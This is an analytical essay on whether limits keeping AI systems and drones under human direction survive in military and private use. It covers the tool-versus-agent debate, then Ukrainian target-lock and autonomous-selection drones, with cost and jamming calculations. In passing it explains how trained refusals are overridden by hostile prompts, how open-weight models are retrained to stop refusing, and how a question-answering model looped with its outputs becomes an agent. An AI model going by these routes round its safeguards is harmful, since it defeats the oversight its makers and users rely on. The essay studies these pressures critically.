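# Whether limits that keep AI a human-directed tool hold in military and private hands

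## What a tool-only constraint is and why it comes under pressure

A tool-only constraint is a limit in design, contract, policy or law that is meant to keep a system under human direction and stop it from choosing its own actions. Many AI systems and drones reach their users with such a constraint. An engineer may build a drone that attacks only on its pilot's command. An AI company's contract may forbid customers to let its model fire weapons without human approval. A defence ministry may order its officers to keep human judgement over the use of force. Governments have been discussing international rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014.

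People usually write tool-only limits early, with particular users in mind. The system then spreads to users its makers did not choose or cannot supervise, a process called diffusion. Those users may include armies, security agencies, companies and armed groups that would gain from dropping the limit. To judge whether the limit still holds, we have to ask both whether the rule stands on paper and whether a person still makes the decision it exists to protect. The answers can differ. A ministry can keep a rule for decades while its staff approve whatever the software proposes, and soldiers can go on picking targets by eye long after a rule has lapsed because they don't trust the software.

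### Tools and agents

This use of "tool" and "agent" comes from a debate about very intelligent machines, in which weapons played little part. In 2012, donors kept asking Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, about the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute had neglected the simple distinction between a tool and an agent.

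Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He described the underlying instructions in two steps. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. A tool then shows the user the calculation, the action's likely consequences and the main alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and so could choose which second step to write. A tool AI gives answers or carries out a set function and leaves the choice of action to a person, while an agent chooses and takes actions itself in pursuit of a goal.

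The separation made the proposal attractive, but it is also the weak point of any constraint built on it. If the only difference is the last instruction, anyone who controls the code can replace that instruction.

Karnofsky knew the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that a programmer who did so would be ignoring common sense about safety out of greed, and would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe agents either. He proposed security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair answer for a reckless programmer, but a much weaker one when an army or a security agency wants the agent, since these are among the bodies that would ordinarily enforce such measures.

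In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader doubted that a gentleman's agreement not to build agents would hold once a student could buy enough computing power for a couple of hundred dollars. Another pointed out that a system that only gives directions is harmless when the directions are for driving, but much less so when they form a large plan that people carry out without understanding it. A third, a system administrator, described first writing a program that answers a question, then, once the answers proved reliable, giving it the power to act with as little human input as possible. He called this a natural progression and added that only long experience and many errors had taught him how to do it safely. In his account, he took the step from tool to agent because it saved work, with no competitor pushing him to.

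Eric Drexler, then writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, defended something close to the tool view on different grounds. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task such as translation or engineering design, with agents as one class of product among many. Drexler argued that developers would have little reason to build a single general agent, because a set of narrower services could do everything useful that it could do, and because competition between versions of a service removes whatever does not help with the task. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that the model still fitted quite well, although language models had taken a path he had not foreseen. But he had also conceded in the 2019 report that a world with such services could supply the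 service of building agents, unless somebody imposed limits.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most developed version of the idea, a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and does not act in it. A world model generates theories that would account for the observed data, and an inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. The paper divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, and argues that agency is dangerous only when all three are present. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have almost no affordances, and it would be trained in a way that should prevent goals from forming. It would also keep no memory between questions, so that it could not carry a plan from one to the next.

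Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a tool-only constraint does not prevent a user from turning their system into an agent, "maybe for military or economic purposes". The user could ask the system what to do to reach some goal, do it, feed the resulting observations back in, and ask again. This requires no retraining and bypasses no safeguard. The system still estimates probabilities as its makers intended, but together with the loop around it, it forms an agent. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for technical guardrails, security around the system's use, and law.

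### Why agents tend to win

Gwern Branwen, a writer on statistics and machine learning, made the best-known case that tool AI will not last, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The "Want" in the title is figurative and refers to users, who get more from a system that acts.

Branwen's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the slowest step comes to dominate the total time. Suppose software takes ten seconds to find a target and a person takes ten seconds to approve it. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If engineers then cut the software's part to one second, the process takes eleven seconds with the person and one second without, so removing the person makes it eleven times as fast. As software improves, users therefore gain more speed by removing human approval, and at some point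 they may accept software that is worse than the person in other respects because it is so much faster. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, where no firm could stay profitable with many people involved in the decision. He adds that leaving people out is risky, because when trading software fails, as it did at the firm Knight Capital, people may not find the fault before the losses mount.

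Tool-only limits come under pressure from the machine's skill as well as its speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, even mistakes like clicking on the wrong square. A person who only checks a better player's work loses the skill to check it. Keeping that person in the process then doesn't guarantee safety, and it gives the user an argument for removing them.

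He applies all this to the military. The US Air Force, he wrote, could not hire and keep enough drone pilots, operational pressure was turning the remaining human control into a rubber stamp, and the Pentagon was sliding towards full autonomy to stay ahead of Russia and China. He supports these claims with a handful of press articles, and the claim about full autonomy is a forecast. The pilot shortage is the stronger point because it does not depend on anybody's intentions. A force that wants to fly more drones than it has pilots must either limit the number of drones or require less of a pilot's work for each one.

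Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data, run experiments and call on other software learns more efficiently than one that cannot. His short proof is that an agent can always choose only to answer, so it can imitate any tool, and it can do better wherever action helps. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when action doesn't help. It applies more to general AI models than to weapons, where the dispute is about the final act rather than how the software learned to see. After the release of GPT-3 in 2020, Branwen noted that a system trained purely to predict text could already imitate agents rather well. That makes the line between tools and agents harder to draw.

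Others reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Bengio and colleagues write that economic and military competition is "selecting for AIs that are more agentic and autonomous". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book on AI risk, says AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, adds another argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand, the most effective resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The post calls this a weaker argument, and it concerns machines much more capable than a drone's computer.

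Branwen allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and fear of correlated failures, such as an enemy hacking a whole fleet of drones, may "slow or stop" the adoption of agents. He insists only that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. His argument leaves open how fast adoption will happen and whether anything will counteract that pressure.

### The reasons armies have to keep control

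In theory, armed forces have selfish reasons to resist this pressure and keep weapons under human direction, and selfish reasons are usually more reliable than unselfish ones. An army is an organisation for making many people do what a few have decided. A weapon that may hit the army's own vehicles, or start a fight that the commander did not order, is a poor instrument whatever the law says about it. Predictability has military value, and so does a chain of command in which somebody answers for each decision.

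Drexler, who makes the argument most carefully, distinguishes strategic from tactical decisions. He expects senior people to keep their authority over strategic decisions, because these allow time, the stakes are high and the criteria are unclear. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from, so giving up control would bring growing risk for a shrinking benefit. In tactical decisions where seconds count, such as those in missile defence or financial trading, he expects competition to push people to hand control to software, because those who hold back may lose.

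This defence of human control over weapons concedes most of that control. It leaves the general in charge of the war plan but not of tactical choices, such as which vehicle to hit in the next half minute. Most tool-only constraints on weapons exist to keep those choices with humans.

Public statements still lean towards control. Outlook India (2026) reports that China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that relevant weapons must remain under human control, and that the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Governments have reasons to make such declarations whether or not they mean to be bound by them. A case from Ukraine is more telling. In June 2026 its defence ministry described new interceptor drones that can carry out most of the interception of a Shahed-type attack drone by themselves,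 though the operator still selects the target and gives the order to engage. This description comes from the ministry that builds the system, but if it is right, a country under heavy attack kept the human choice in a task where speed matters a great deal and the target carries no people.

Some people in the military AI business would go further. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, a 2025 paper from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, quotes Alex Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, on battle strategies that adapt in real time "with AI agents at the helm". Scale AI was working on Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to bring AI into military planning so that staffs can make critical decisions at "machine speed". Project Ploughshares replies that agentic warfare is a choice and that states can still constrain it. The group campaigns on the subject, so its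 hope is not evidence of what states will do, but it raises good questions about control. It asks whether control is meaningful if one person supervises a fleet of drones and cannot intervene in time, or if an operator approves a target that a neural network proposed for reasons nobody can follow. In such cases a person may have only nominal control, meaning that they formally give approval but have too little time or information to judge.

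### When a weapon counts as autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that, once a person switches them on, "can select and apply force to targets without further human intervention", in the wording given by Outlook India. Sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or speed, and software compares these with a target profile that somebody defined beforehand. The person who activates the weapon may therefore not know which object it will strike, or when. Under this definition, a weapon is not autonomous just because it flies without a pilot or uses AI. For example, a drone may find its own way across a front line but still wait for an operator to choose the target.

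Military writers often classify weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part after launch. States have not agreed on these labels as legal categories. Which label applies depends on the situation as much as on the machine. If a drone picks its own targets while an operator watches over a radio link, the human is on the loop. If the link is lost, the human is out of the loop, even though the drone and its software have not changed.

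Jamming constantly breaks radio links in modern war. This radio interference, which cuts a drone off from its pilot or from satellite navigation, is the main reason small drones have moved step by step towards autonomy. The usual starting point is the FPV drone, a small, cheap attack drone whose pilot sees through its camera. In manual flight, the pilot steers the drone into the target, and the attack usually fails if the video cuts out before impact.

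The next step is target lock, which engineers also call last-mile autonomy or terminal guidance. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way even if the link drops. The pilot may then lose the chance to change his mind, for instance if a civilian car pulls up in the final seconds.

The next step is autonomous target selection. Someone sets a category or an area before launch, such as "armoured vehicles in this square", and the software picks the object to attack. The weapon meets the Red Cross definition only at this step. A tool-only constraint depends on distinguishing this step from target lock, but an observer on the ground may not be able to tell them apart, since in both cases a drone with a dead radio link flies into a vehicle. The two are also close in engineering terms, though a tracker follows the patch of the image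 that the pilot marked, while a selector has to recognise a kind of object without help.

Armies also use software that does not control weapons, such as decision-support systems. These propose targets or plans for a person to approve, so they are tools in Karnofsky's sense. They can still influence what gets attacked if that approval becomes a formality.

### Where a constraint can sit, and who can remove it

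A limit on a system has to be located somewhere, and the location decides who can take it away.

| Where the limit sits | What it looks like | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | A drone that strikes only on a pilot's signal | Anyone who holds the device and can replace its software or computer |
| A model's training | An AI model that refuses certain requests, or that only answers questions | The maker; anyone who can retrain a copy; in part, any user who finds a way round |
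| A contract | Terms that forbid particular uses | The two parties together; the customer alone, by changing supplier or by breach |
| An army's own rules | A directive that requires human judgement | The ministry that issued it, or its government |
| International law | A treaty that bans or restricts a class of weapon | The states that joined, by amendment or withdrawal; states that stay out are not bound by it |

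Limits built into hardware and software look the firmest because they don't depend on anyone's good will, but they hold only while the maker controls the device. A buyer with a workshop keeps the device permanently, and a competent programmer could then add what Karnofsky treats as a separable second step, executing the action the system has calculated.

A limit trained into a model is more deeply embedded than one written in code, but the record so far is not encouraging. Bengio and colleagues note that hostile prompts can easily override what a language model has learned about which requests to refuse. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it without its maker's involvement, a user can also retrain it to stop refusing. Running a question-answering model in a loop can turn it into an agent without changing its training.

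By contrast, a supplier can enforce a contractual usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with its product, only while it can see what they do and cut off their service. AI companies that run their models on their own computers have this power, which a drone maker loses once the drone leaves the factory. But the policy binds only those who agreed to it, not someone who steals the product, buys it second-hand or goes to a less strict supplier.

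When an army limits itself by its own rules, it can often change them without outside approval. The rules still have some force, because large organisations build staff, procedures and careers around them, and officers who break them risk punishment. But when a rule becomes a disadvantage in a war, the people it hampers are close to the people who can change it.

International law is the hardest kind of limit to repeal and covers the most parties, but each state decides whether to join a treaty, and armed groups do not sign them. The existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. They require an attacker to distinguish civilians from military objectives and to avoid excessive civilian harm. They do not explicitly require a person to choose each target, and much of the diplomatic debate is about whether a new rule should.

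### What it means for a constraint to survive

People often mean different things when they say that a limit "held" or "collapsed", so it helps to define the tests beforehand. The first is whether the contract clause, directive or design rule is still in force and exceptions have not made it meaningless. The second is whether a person still chooses the target, with enough time and information to make a real choice. The third is whether the limit binds anyone who later gets the system through sale, capture, theft, copying or imitation.

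Passing one test does not mean that a limit passes the others. An army may keep its directive word for word while its officers approve long lists of proposed targets in seconds, without really choosing them. An armed group may buy civilian drones in breach of every term of sale and fly each one by hand into a target that a fighter picked. Humans still make every decision in that case, but only because the group has no software to make them. A company may hold its customer to a clause for years and then lose the work to a competitor that does not require one.

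The tests also require different evidence. Anyone can read a published directive, but whether a person really chose a target depends on what happened in a control room or inside a drone's computer. Outsiders mostly learn about that from the parties to the conflict or from wreckage.

### When autonomy pays: an illustration

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how jamming and caution conflict. It is not an estimate for any real weapon.

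An attacker has a drone ready to launch and can either leave the choice of target to a pilot or hand it to software. Let V be the value of a hit and L the loss from a wrong strike, both as the attacker counts them, and let q be the chance that the radio link lasts until impact. The software hits a proper target with probability a and strikes something wrong with probability e. The pilot, as long as the link lasts, does so with probabilities h and f. If the link fails, the piloted drone achieves nothing and harms nothing. The software does not need the link. Autonomy then pays when

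aV − eL > q(hV − fL).

Take a = 0.4, e = 0.1, h = 0.7, f = 0.02 and V = 1, so that the pilot has nearly twice the software's hits and a fifth of its errors. If the attacker counts a wrong strike as heavily as a hit (L = 1), the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.68q, so autonomy is the better choice once q falls below about 0.44. If he counts a wrong strike three times as heavily (L = 3), the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.64q, so q must fall below about 0.16. At L = 4 the software's errors cancel out its hits, and no amount of jamming makes autonomy worthwhile. For an attacker who doesn't care what else he hits (L = 0), autonomy is the better choice when the link fails more than about 43% of the time.

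So the same jammer and software can push one user past the switching point and leave another well short of it. This matters for diffusion, because a system's later users may have a very different L from the one its makers expected. A rule with real penalties strengthens restraint by raising L, while better software weakens it. In the cautious case, with L = 3, halving the software's error rate to 0.05 raises the switching point from 0.16 to about 0.39. A restraint that depended on the software's errors would then be mostly gone, even though nobody had changed a rule or decided to care less about mistakes.

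The calculation simplifies in several ways. It uses the attacker's value for L, which the people under the drone would set differently. It treats errors as independent, but a software fault affects every copy. It ignores the enemy's responses, such as decoys to fool the software or stronger jamming to cut off the pilot. It also compares one autonomous drone with one piloted drone, which ignores Branwen's point about the shortage of pilots. If one person can launch three autonomous drones in the time it takes to fly one by hand, the left side at L = 1 becomes 0.9, more than the pilot could achieve even with a perfect link. Where drones are cheap and pilots scarce, the wish to save labour could lead to autonomy even without jamming.

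The inequality's largest omission is target lock, which needs the link only until the pilot has marked a target. The inequality compares only a pilot who needs the link until impact and software that never needs it. Suppose the link lasts until impact in three flights out of ten, but until the marking in eight out of ten. With L = 1, the piloted drone is then worth about 0.20 and the autonomous one 0.30, while a drone with target lock is worth about 0.54 if it hits and errs at the pilot's rates. A real tracker will sometimes slip onto the wrong object, so the true figure should be lower, but the margin is wide. An attacker in this position has good reason to automate the last seconds of the flight but little reason to automate the choice of target. The case for automating that choice grows stronger if jamming reaches the drone before the pilot has found anything to mark, or if the army runs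 out of people to mark targets.

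## Ukraine: piloted drones whose software finishes the attack

Heavy jamming, cheap drones and a shortage of pilots favour target lock on the front line in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine both fly small attack drones in huge numbers, and since 2023 both have worked on software that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact. In the standard arrangement, the pilot still chooses the target. That seems to have held for most short-range drones, but it is much less clear whether it holds for a newer class that flies up to 200 kilometres.

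### How jamming breaks an attack

In a manual attack, the pilot sits several kilometres from his FPV drone, receiving its video and sending commands by radio. He can break off the attack at any moment before impact, as long as both signals get through.

The link often fails near the end of the flight, when trees or rising ground can come between the diving drone and the pilot's antenna. The picture may then vanish even if nobody is jamming. Jamming can also break the link near the start, too early for target lock to help. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a survey by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, cites the head of a Ukrainian drone maker, who complains that Russian jammers along the front line made it hard to keep contact with a drone from launch.

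Jamming makes roughly 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones crash before they reach their targets, according to New York Times reporting relayed by the drone news site DroneXL (2026). *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes how Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team for six months from late 2024, was left "a bit disillusioned" because the drones were so easy to jam.

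According to Defence Matters, a drone with target lock hands the final run to its guidance computer once the onboard camera confirms that the marked target is in view. The Times puts this last stretch at about 400 yards, and The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company that makes one of the best-known modules, puts it at 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so if the link has gone, the pilot's decision is 18 seconds old when the drone hits.

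The pilot's view of the target may also be poor to begin with. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot describes a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank, which he said he could not have hit without the software's help. The article's wording does not establish what the vehicle was. Target lock keeps the drone on the target the pilot chose, even if the pilot misidentified it.

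Early trackers followed a patch of pixels and lost it when a vehicle drove through shadow or under trees. The Fourth Law's main improvement, according to the Kyiv Independent, was software that recognises the target as an object and so can keep tracking it. Software that can recognise an armoured vehicle after losing sight of it for a second also has part of what it needs to find one that no pilot has marked.

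### Cables and relays

Drones can also resist jamming by using a fibre-optic cable instead of software. The drone unreels a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries video and commands without radio interference. The pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment. This keeps the drone under human control more reliably than an ordinary radio link does, because the cable connection hardly ever drops.

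The use of fibre-optic drones in Ukraine is evidence against the claim that jamming forces armies into autonomy. For about a year, both armies faced intense jamming and mostly chose these drones, which kept full human control. According to the Institute for the Study of War, both sides had trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and put their effort into fibre-optic drones instead. Russia used them in combat from mid-2024. They were easy to mass-produce and accurate against armoured equipment. In May 2025, a Ukrainian company commander said his side was concentrating on fibre too, and the government was racing to catch up with Russian production.

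Most drones still fly by radio and both sides still jam them, so Ifri, a French institute for international relations, goes too far when it writes that fibre made the jamming contest obsolete in 2024. A fibre-guided drone also has to carry its cable, which can snag, limits the drone's range and leaves less weight for the battery or warhead. Each drone still needs its own pilot, who has to stay within reach of the front.

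Another answer is to relay the signal through a second drone, which flies higher or further back so that hills and distance matter less. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian units using cheap Molniya fixed-wing drones this way from about September 2025 to strike Ukrainian supply routes 20 to 25 kilometres behind the front. In a mesh network, many drones relay each other's signals, so the loss of one need not cut off the rest. The Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Russia began using such networks in 2025 and relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026. Makers also keep improving the radios. In May 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described tests in which new FPV models flew up to 25 kilometres and engaged targets under several kinds of electronic interference.

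All of these keep the pilot in charge, although relays and better radios can still be jammed. The Hindustan Times says Russia was the first to use fibre at scale, while Ukraine pushed onboard AI, though Russia also built the V2U, a drone that selects its own targets. The two armies faced much the same interference but leaned towards different solutions, so jamming must not have been the only factor. Ukraine's other reason was mainly its shortage of people.

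### From failed locks to mass use

The first widely noticed attempt at automatic target lock was on Russia's Lancet-3, a small attack drone that circles before it dives. The lock malfunctioned in late 2023 and early 2024. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still considered talk of an AI drone revolution premature because neither side had used such drones at scale on the battlefield. A Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" after almost two years of testing. He said it worked tolerably on fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters struggled to follow moving targets. He also said FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

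Six weeks later The Fourth Law claimed exactly that distance when it unveiled its TFL-1 module. *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (Hubina, 2025) reports the company's claim that an onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres and can home in on moving targets. Both statements may be true, because the module has its own camera. But the earlier one came from a developer explaining his difficulties, and such a statement usually deserves more trust than one from a company announcing a funding round.

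*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington based on dozens of interviews, found that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. That was equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built that year. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Breaking Defense (2025) that the true total might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, which would have meant about a million. The June assessment suggests that Ukraine was far short of that number halfway through the year.

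The situation changed in 2026, first for "middle-strike" drones, which fly further than FPVs and hit roads, depots and convoys in the rear. The best known is the Hornet, made by Perennial Autonomy, a US company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan (2026) writes that Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months before September 2026 and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Both claims come from one unnamed defence source.

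Other evidence supports the trend but can't confirm the number. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, reports 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, after a rise that began in January. The Janes figure of 10,000 Hornets in three months would be over 3,000 a month. The gap does not refute that figure, because analysts can count only the strikes that leave public traces, the months differ, and convoys are not the only targets. But it is a reason not to assume that every launch hit a target.

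Even at that pace, Hornets are a small part of the drone war. Forty thousand a year would be about 2% of the drones Ukraine built in 2024. Axe's figures similarly put Ukraine's yearly output at millions of FPVs and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones.

The share of FPVs that now have target lock is uncertain. Axe writes that AI guidance reached them on a large scale in 2025 and has largely solved the jamming problem. That is hard to reconcile with the Times, which reported in 2026 that jamming still brings down nine in ten. If the Times is right, most FPVs cannot be flying with a working lock.

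### The ministry's tenfold rise and its test

In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. Brave1 is the government's defence innovation cluster. The ministry gave no starting number, so the rise could be from a hundred strikes to a thousand or from a thousand to ten thousand. The increase also doesn't show that the software got better, since ten times as many drones with the same hit rate would produce the same result.

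The announcement gives more detail on how the ministry decides what to buy. Seven companies took part in a test that used the same scenario for all of them. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

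This is a real advance on the year before, because the test covers both the distance and the moving target that the manufacturer had complained about. But three attempts are little evidence of reliability. If a module hits with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of hitting at least twice and passing is 3p² − 2p³. A module that hits only half the time has an even chance of a recommendation, and one that hits 70% of the time passes in 78% of cases. The ministry's description also doesn't mention jamming, decoys or civilian traffic. The test measured whether the software can follow a vehicle that a person has already chosen to hit. That is the right test for target lock, but a poor guide to how the software would behave if it had to choose the target itself.

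### What a hit costs

The Fourth Law's claims for its TFL-1 module show why an army would want target lock on every drone. In July 2025 the company claimed the module raises the success rate of FPV missions two to five times and adds 10 to 20% to the cost, according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025).

If an ordinary drone costs C and hits with probability p, each hit costs C/p on average. If the module multiplies the hit rate by k and adds a fraction c to the price, the cost per hit falls to (1 + c)/k of the original. That is 1.1/5, or 22%, in the company's best case and 1.2/2, or 60%, in its worst.

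By February 2026, the company had lowered its maximum claim to four times, for about 10% more cost, according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures investment to advance drone AI for Ukraine* (2026).

| Assumption | Hit rate multiplied by | Added cost | Cost per hit, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company claim, July 2025 | 2 to 5 | 10–20% | 22–60% |
| Company claim, February 2026 | 2 to 4 | about 10% | 28–55% |
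| A unit that already hits 65% of the time and rises to 100% | 1.54 | 10–20% | 72–78% |

The last row shows that the possible improvement depends on a unit's existing hit rate. Yuriy Filatov, who headed unmanned systems at the Third Assault Brigade, claimed a hit rate of 65% in an interview with Бутченко (2024), *65% of our drones hit the enemy*. Even a perfect module could not double that rate. The company's multiples can apply only to units that miss most of the time, though the 90% loss figure suggests that there are many such units.

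Defence Matters notes that no independent test data have appeared. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhniuk, gave the Kyiv Independent a preliminary figure from a single brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80%. CSIS reports a similar rise in success rates for autonomous navigation in general, from 10–20% to 70–80%, with one or two drones doing a job that used to take eight or nine. CSIS is independent of the company, but its study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. It adds that forces often count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success, so some of these successes may be near misses.

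The most useful figures come from soldiers who bought the module. One unit hit its targets in all of its first ten test launches. In the Nemesis brigade, which bought 100 modules, a pilot said that roughly half of the first 20 combat strikes succeeded. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites Le Monde for both accounts. A lower success rate in combat than in testing is expected. Twenty launches is a small sample, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If the brigade previously hit 20% of the time, a 50% rate would be two and a half times as high, in the lower part of the company's range. If it previously hit 40% of the time, the rate would have risen by only a quarter, and the saving per hit would almost disappear.

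Even so, the module can easily save money and labour without choosing the target. It adds 10 to 20% to the cost, so it pays for itself once it raises the hit rate by a larger proportion. The saving in labour is larger still, because a pilot who can fly ten attacks in a shift gets two hits at a 20% hit rate and five at 50%.

### The shortage of pilots

Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, hunts Ukrainian drone pilots behind the front, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief, a US national security outlet. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't name the brigade, so the figure shows how bad a week can get but is little guide to the usual rate of loss. The article also reports that Ukrainian front-line units work at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and that the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, disclosed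 on taking office that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilisation. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) puts Russia's advantage in manpower at roughly three to one.

CSIS found that commanders and industry share the goal of replacing soldiers in direct combat with unmanned systems, though they had not written it into any formal strategy. Much of this effort relies on remote control, although it is often described as a drive for autonomy. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that people operated remotely. The Cipher Brief reports that ground robots, also under remote control, held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025. In the near term, Fedorov aims to let pilots fly their drones from anywhere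 in the country. A pilot in Lviv can choose a target as carefully as one in a trench, and perhaps more carefully, because he is not under fire.

Remote piloting protects the pilot, but it still requires one, along with a radio link that can be jammed. Target lock also makes training easier. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day, whereas manual flight required long practice. This makes more soldiers available as pilots, but one pilot still cannot attack several vehicles at once unless the software does some of the searching. A Ukrainian drone developer with the call sign Walrus said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that a single operator could control strikes on several targets at the same time, which would greatly reduce the need for operators.

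### Who picks the Hornet's target

With the Hornet, it is hard to tell whether the software only locks on to a target or also selects it. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them on to Russian military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said the Hornet's partial AI guidance lets it "independently select its target" (*How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana).

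The defence ministry describes much the same steps for its middle-strike drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. An operator flies the drone to a designated grid square. Onboard software then takes over, locates the drone by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, and searches the video for military equipment. Once it recognises a valid target, the software assigns the tracking marker, which the pilot does in an FPV attack with target lock. The drone then dives.

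If that description is complete, these drones meet the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon. But it may be incomplete, because an operator with a working video link could watch the marker appear and approve or cancel the attack. RSIS calls the drones semi-autonomous, and Kateryna Stepanenko, Barros's colleague at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that "the automatic decision-making component is still missing" on both sides. These experts may be using words differently, or a person may confirm the target on some flights and not on others. The published accounts show that the software can go from search to dive without the pilot, but not how often it does.

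Russian soldiers have at least begun to act as if drones were using recognition software to find them. They paint zebra stripes on their vehicles. Experts think the stripes should confuse a model trained on the normal outlines and camouflage of military vehicles. They would not make a vehicle harder for a human pilot to notice, and might make it easier.

The strongest practical reason to have a person choose the target is that people still recognise targets better than the software does. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that pilots could spot, even though the developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks to train on. Other sources worried about false positives and attacks on their own side. Better recognition takes better cameras and more computing power, which add money and weight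 to a single-use drone. The Kyiv Independent's investigation, which DroneXL summarised in October 2025, concluded that hardware kept full autonomy "well out of reach".

These obstacles may not last. The officer called better recognition "just a matter of time", and Merlin Hipp, the founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, expected the next version of his model to match the best pilots. Hipp has a product to sell, though, and a laptop demonstration doesn't show how the model would perform in battle. Walrus, who had less reason to boast, said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely, and expected adoption to increase within 18 months. The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026, in which a Russian drone apparently chose its own target, suggests that he was roughly right.

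### What officials say about the decision

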